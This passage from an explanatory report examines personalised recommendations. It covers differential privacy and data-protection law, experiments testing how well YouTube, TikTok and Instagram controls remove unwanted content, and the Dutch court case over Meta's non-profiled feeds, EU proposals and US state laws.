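**Differential privacy** adds random noise so that one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose each phone reports whether its owner watched a certain video, but half the time it reports the result of a coin toss instead. The phone reports yes 75% of the time if the owner watched the video and 25% of the time if not. The factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1, and nobody can be sure from a report whether that owner watched the video. If 40% of phones report yes, the true share is about (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30%. With 10,000 phones, the noise widens the margin of error from about 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points. With 100 phones the margin is 19 points, so people with rare interests get the least accurate service.

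The loss of accuracy can be modest when there is plenty of data. *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (McSherry and Mironov, 2009) adapted several leading methods from the Netflix contest to provide differential privacy, and still made better predictions than Netflix's own system. However, the protection weakens as a person's data contributes to more results. After ten independent reports like the one above, the factor could reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Differential privacy also does not prevent software from learning a general pattern and applying it to an individual. A model could learn from protected data that men who like the musical *Wicked* are more often gay, and then apply this to a man who has just liked it.

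### Data-protection duties

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, a contract or its legitimate interests. It must also have a specific purpose, collect no more data than that purpose requires, and keep it no longer than necessary. The legal basis affects how much control people have. Netflix told Veale that it needed the choices he made in *Bandersnatch* to fulfil its contract with him. He argued that it should rely on consent, which he could refuse, or legitimate interests, to which he could object. The law firm Withers argues that only express consent would be enough.

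The GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from using profiles based on such data to target advertisements, and gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed that isn't based on profiling. California's main consumer privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information.

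Zaman and Garimella, drawing on work by the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, argue that the GDPR nevertheless offers almost no protection against inferred data. The 2022 ruling suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for sensitive traits. But people can hardly challenge an inference they don't know about, and software may make an inference for a single answer or advertisement without storing it.

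The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Whether data counts as anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost and available technology. A set of film ratings that only specialists could match to names in 2008 may no longer count as anonymous, because an AI agent can now do the matching from a few sentences of instructions.

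## Can people correct or switch off personalisation?

Most large platforms let people reject a single item. Some also let them edit a list of interests, clear their history or choose a feed that ignores it. Companies often measure these controls by how many people use them, as TikTok does with its keyword filters. But users care whether a control changes their later recommendations, and only a comparison with recommendations made without it can show that.

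### Buttons that reject one video

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback controls in 2022. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports on 22,722 volunteers with a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. In four groups, clicking the button sent YouTube one particular kind of feedback, and in a control group it sent nothing. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos to see how often YouTube later recommended something similar to a rejected video.

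| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that Mozilla selected as likely to be similar. Mozilla's software estimated that about 2.3% of all recommendations in the control group resembled a given rejected video. If the best button also prevented 43% of those, a person would see about 13 unwanted recommendations in 1,000 instead of 23.

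YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option reduced the rejected channel's share of later recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%, but did not remove it completely. Some participants may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case. According to Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, YouTube objected that Mozilla's study did not "take into account how our systems actually work".

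Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for "Not interested", also with data from 2022. Their automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then repeated a single action to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the actions had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

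The two results are compatible because the automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and watched nothing else on the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have watched similar videos between clicks. The 88% is therefore what a very determined person could achieve on the homepage, and the 11% is closer to what most people would experience. In a survey of 300 American adults, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. People who knew the buttons thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, which contradicts the automated test but agrees with Mozilla's experiment on real users.

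Kaplan and colleagues gave several automated TikTok accounts the same viewing history. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched cooking videos, and replayed it from new accounts. They then had the new accounts behave differently from one another for 200 videos each.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
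| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then tapped "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Accounts that tapped the button had feeds that were not significantly different from an unpersonalised one. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, tapping the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

Some copies then began watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs, meaning that the account received significantly more of it than a copy that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button, it returned in five of 15. The topic's return would suit someone who had changed their mind about cooking, but it could undo a lot of effort for someone trying to stop gambling who watches a few betting videos in a weak moment.

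These results look better for TikTok than the European Commission's finding that "Not Interested" stops working after a while. But the automated accounts tapped the button on every matching video their software recognised, for 400 videos at most, and few people are that consistent. Automated tests may also understate how well a control works, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found signs that the recommender may ignore deliberate actions by automated accounts in some test set-ups.

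### Editing a list of interests

On Instagram, people can correct the interests inferred about them instead of rejecting videos one by one. Users accept most of the interests that Meta's software displays, and can remove the others or type in new ones. Guo and colleagues explain that the software stores these edits separately from its own inferences, so later behaviour can't overwrite them and they stay until the user changes them.

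On the day people added new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. Meta tested how much of this was due to the additions by removing the parts of the system that act on added interests, one after another, for randomly chosen groups of users.

| Part removed, in order | Fall in the share of new interests with a matching video that day |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for matching videos | 8.7 percentage points |
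| Reserved places near the top of the feed | 11.1 points |
| Dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All three | 33.5 points |

Roughly 46% of new interests (79.6 minus 33.5) would apparently have received a matching video anyway, though the experiment used a slightly narrower measure. Less than half of the 79.6% therefore seems to be due to the system acting on the edit. One matching video is also a weak test, although matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users with declared interests.

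The dedicated search is necessary because ranking can only reorder the videos that an earlier stage has selected. Suppose a woman who has never watched a painting video adds "painting" to her list. If the usual process picks 1,000 candidates and none is about painting, multiplying the score of every painting video by ten would not change her feed. If the search adds 50 painting videos, the software can promote them. They may still need the higher scores, because there is no evidence yet that she will watch them. The size of each loss in the table depends on the order of removal. If Meta had removed the search first, removing the higher scores next would probably have caused a smaller loss, because they would have applied to fewer videos.

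To remove an interest, the software has to recognise every video that belongs to it. Meta's existing filter blocks videos by their assigned group, so if a user suppresses reality TV, a reality TV clip grouped with celebrity news could get through. Meta tested an additional step that lowers the ranking of videos similar to a suppressed interest. Compared with the filter alone, this cut the share of suppressed interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and 24.0% after 28 days. These reductions are relative, so if, for example, 40% of suppressed interests had reappeared on the first day with the filter alone, about 35% would still reappear with the additional step.

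A system can also over-adapt to edits, since somebody who adds "painting" may not want a feed full of it. Meta's system counts how many matching videos a person has recently received, including those the ordinary recommender chose, and promotes the topic less as the count rises. In a six-day experiment, replacing a daily count with a real-time one reduced Meta's measure of days with topic flooding by 15.4%.

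An edit can also lose its effect on the feed over time. Meta's software used to stop searching for videos on a declared interest once the interest reached a certain age. A newer version gives priority to interests that have recently had the least exposure. This change raised by 8.34% the share of active interests for which the user watched a matching video for at least three seconds.

People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared and 9.90% of other recommended videos. Using the feed's controls, they gave matching videos 6.44 positive taps for every negative one, compared with 2.95 for other videos. But they were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip matching videos within three seconds, and they spent 10% less time on each.

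When Meta's feed followed people's instructions, it did slightly worse on viewing time but better on likes and deliberate taps. Someone who asks for painting videos, for example, may like the idea of painting more than watching it. The software may also choose painting videos badly at first because it doesn't know which kind the person enjoys. The comparison can't settle this because it was between different videos, not randomly assigned groups of people.

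### Resets and feeds without profiling

A reset deletes or ignores the old profile, but the person's habits stay the same and the software can relearn them quickly. In the TikTok audit, a new account watched 25 cooking videos from a search and then every cooking video it recognised in its feed. Cooking made up 89 of the first 200 videos in that feed, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. A typical user of the Chinese platform described earlier receives 200 videos in half a day. A reset is therefore more useful to somebody whose profile is wrong or out of date than to somebody who keeps watching things they would rather avoid.

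The Twitter audit and the Bluesky experiment described earlier suggest that people who have already chosen whom to follow lose little by switching to a chronological feed, and avoid some anger. But switching doesn't undo all of the algorithm's effects, because they keep following any accounts it led them to, as people did on X.

People lose more without personalisation when they have no followed accounts to fall back on, as happened to Alibaba's customers when their personal data wasn't used. A short-video app that ignored both its users' histories and the accounts they follow would have to rely on general popularity, which would work worst for people with unusual tastes.

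It is unclear how many people use these options. Kaplan and colleagues cite research in which few people used controls over unwanted content because the controls were ineffective or hard to use. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026) notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to study how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

### The right to choose a feed in the EU

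Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender system without profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several versions, it must let people switch between them directly and easily from the part of the app where the recommendations appear.

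Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta under these articles in September 2025. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but they were hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom, finding that having to switch feeds repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed users' autonomy.

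The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to reach for Dutch users. According to Fabbri, Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the national election later that month. A higher court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, but left about 4% of users on the old version until at least mid-March, citing technical problems.

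On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*. It kept the penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance but doubled the maximum to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The group had also complained that the feed without profiling lacked essential functions, but the court did not rule on this because the group had made no claim about it. People who choose such a feed may therefore lose other functions as well as personalisation.

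Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported in August that Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders. Checking had taken months, partly because Meta showed different users different versions of the same screen. The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, it may be able to give Dutch users the same version as the rest of the EU again. Meta has also said it will use full proceedings to contest the finding that it broke the law.

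The case established that a user's choice about personalisation has to last, at least in the Netherlands for now. It did not examine how that choice affected people's feeds or the time they spent on the apps, and Fabbri asks whether users will use the control at all.

### Proposed EU rules and American state laws

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. Users would be able to disable addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Disabling such features would not by itself change what the recommender selects. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term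 "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Neither proposal is law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted, the day after that proposal was published, that the European Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to take positions on it. The academics Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of its ideas in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but think parts of the text need clarification or substantive improvement.

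Some US states have turned personalised feeds off by default for minors instead of giving them an off switch. California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors a personalised feed unless a parent agrees, and New York passed a similar law in 2024. California's law was still in dispute in court in October. If its age rule takes effect in January as planned, adults who refuse an age check could also lose their personalised feeds.

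### Defaults and the cost of effort

People use a control much more often when it takes slightly less effort. YouTube's feedback options take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. People who saw Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who did not, but individuals varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant.

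Effort is a particular problem for people who watch out of habit. In the two-selves model, a person considers whether to stop only after a video that has not hooked them. Suppose two people each press "Not Interested" at one in five of those moments. Over 100 videos, a person hooked by half of them has 50 such moments and presses the button ten times, while a person hooked by 90% has ten moments and presses it twice. The second person needs the control more but uses it less, although both object to the feed equally when they stop to think. A company that looked only at button presses could conclude that the second person was more satisfied.

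Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission's proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. That total also covers areas such as subscriptions and influencer marketing, so it does not isolate the benefit of an off switch for endless scrolling.

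A protective default, such as turning autoplay off, reaches people who would never open a settings page, but it also affects people who were happy with the old setting. Someone who likes autoplay can turn it back on in a few seconds. If personalisation is off by default, though, people who don't know they can turn it on may get a worse feed for years, and small creators with specialised audiences may lose viewers. The case for a protective default is therefore stronger for autoplay than for the whole recommender.

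A protective default can also fail, because someone who can turn autoplay back on in the middle of a session may do so on impulse. Delaying the change until the next day would let them decide when they are calmer. The screen-time experiment described earlier supports letting people decide in advance. Its participants had to set the limits themselves, though, so an app would do better to offer the choice when someone first opens it than to put it in a menu.
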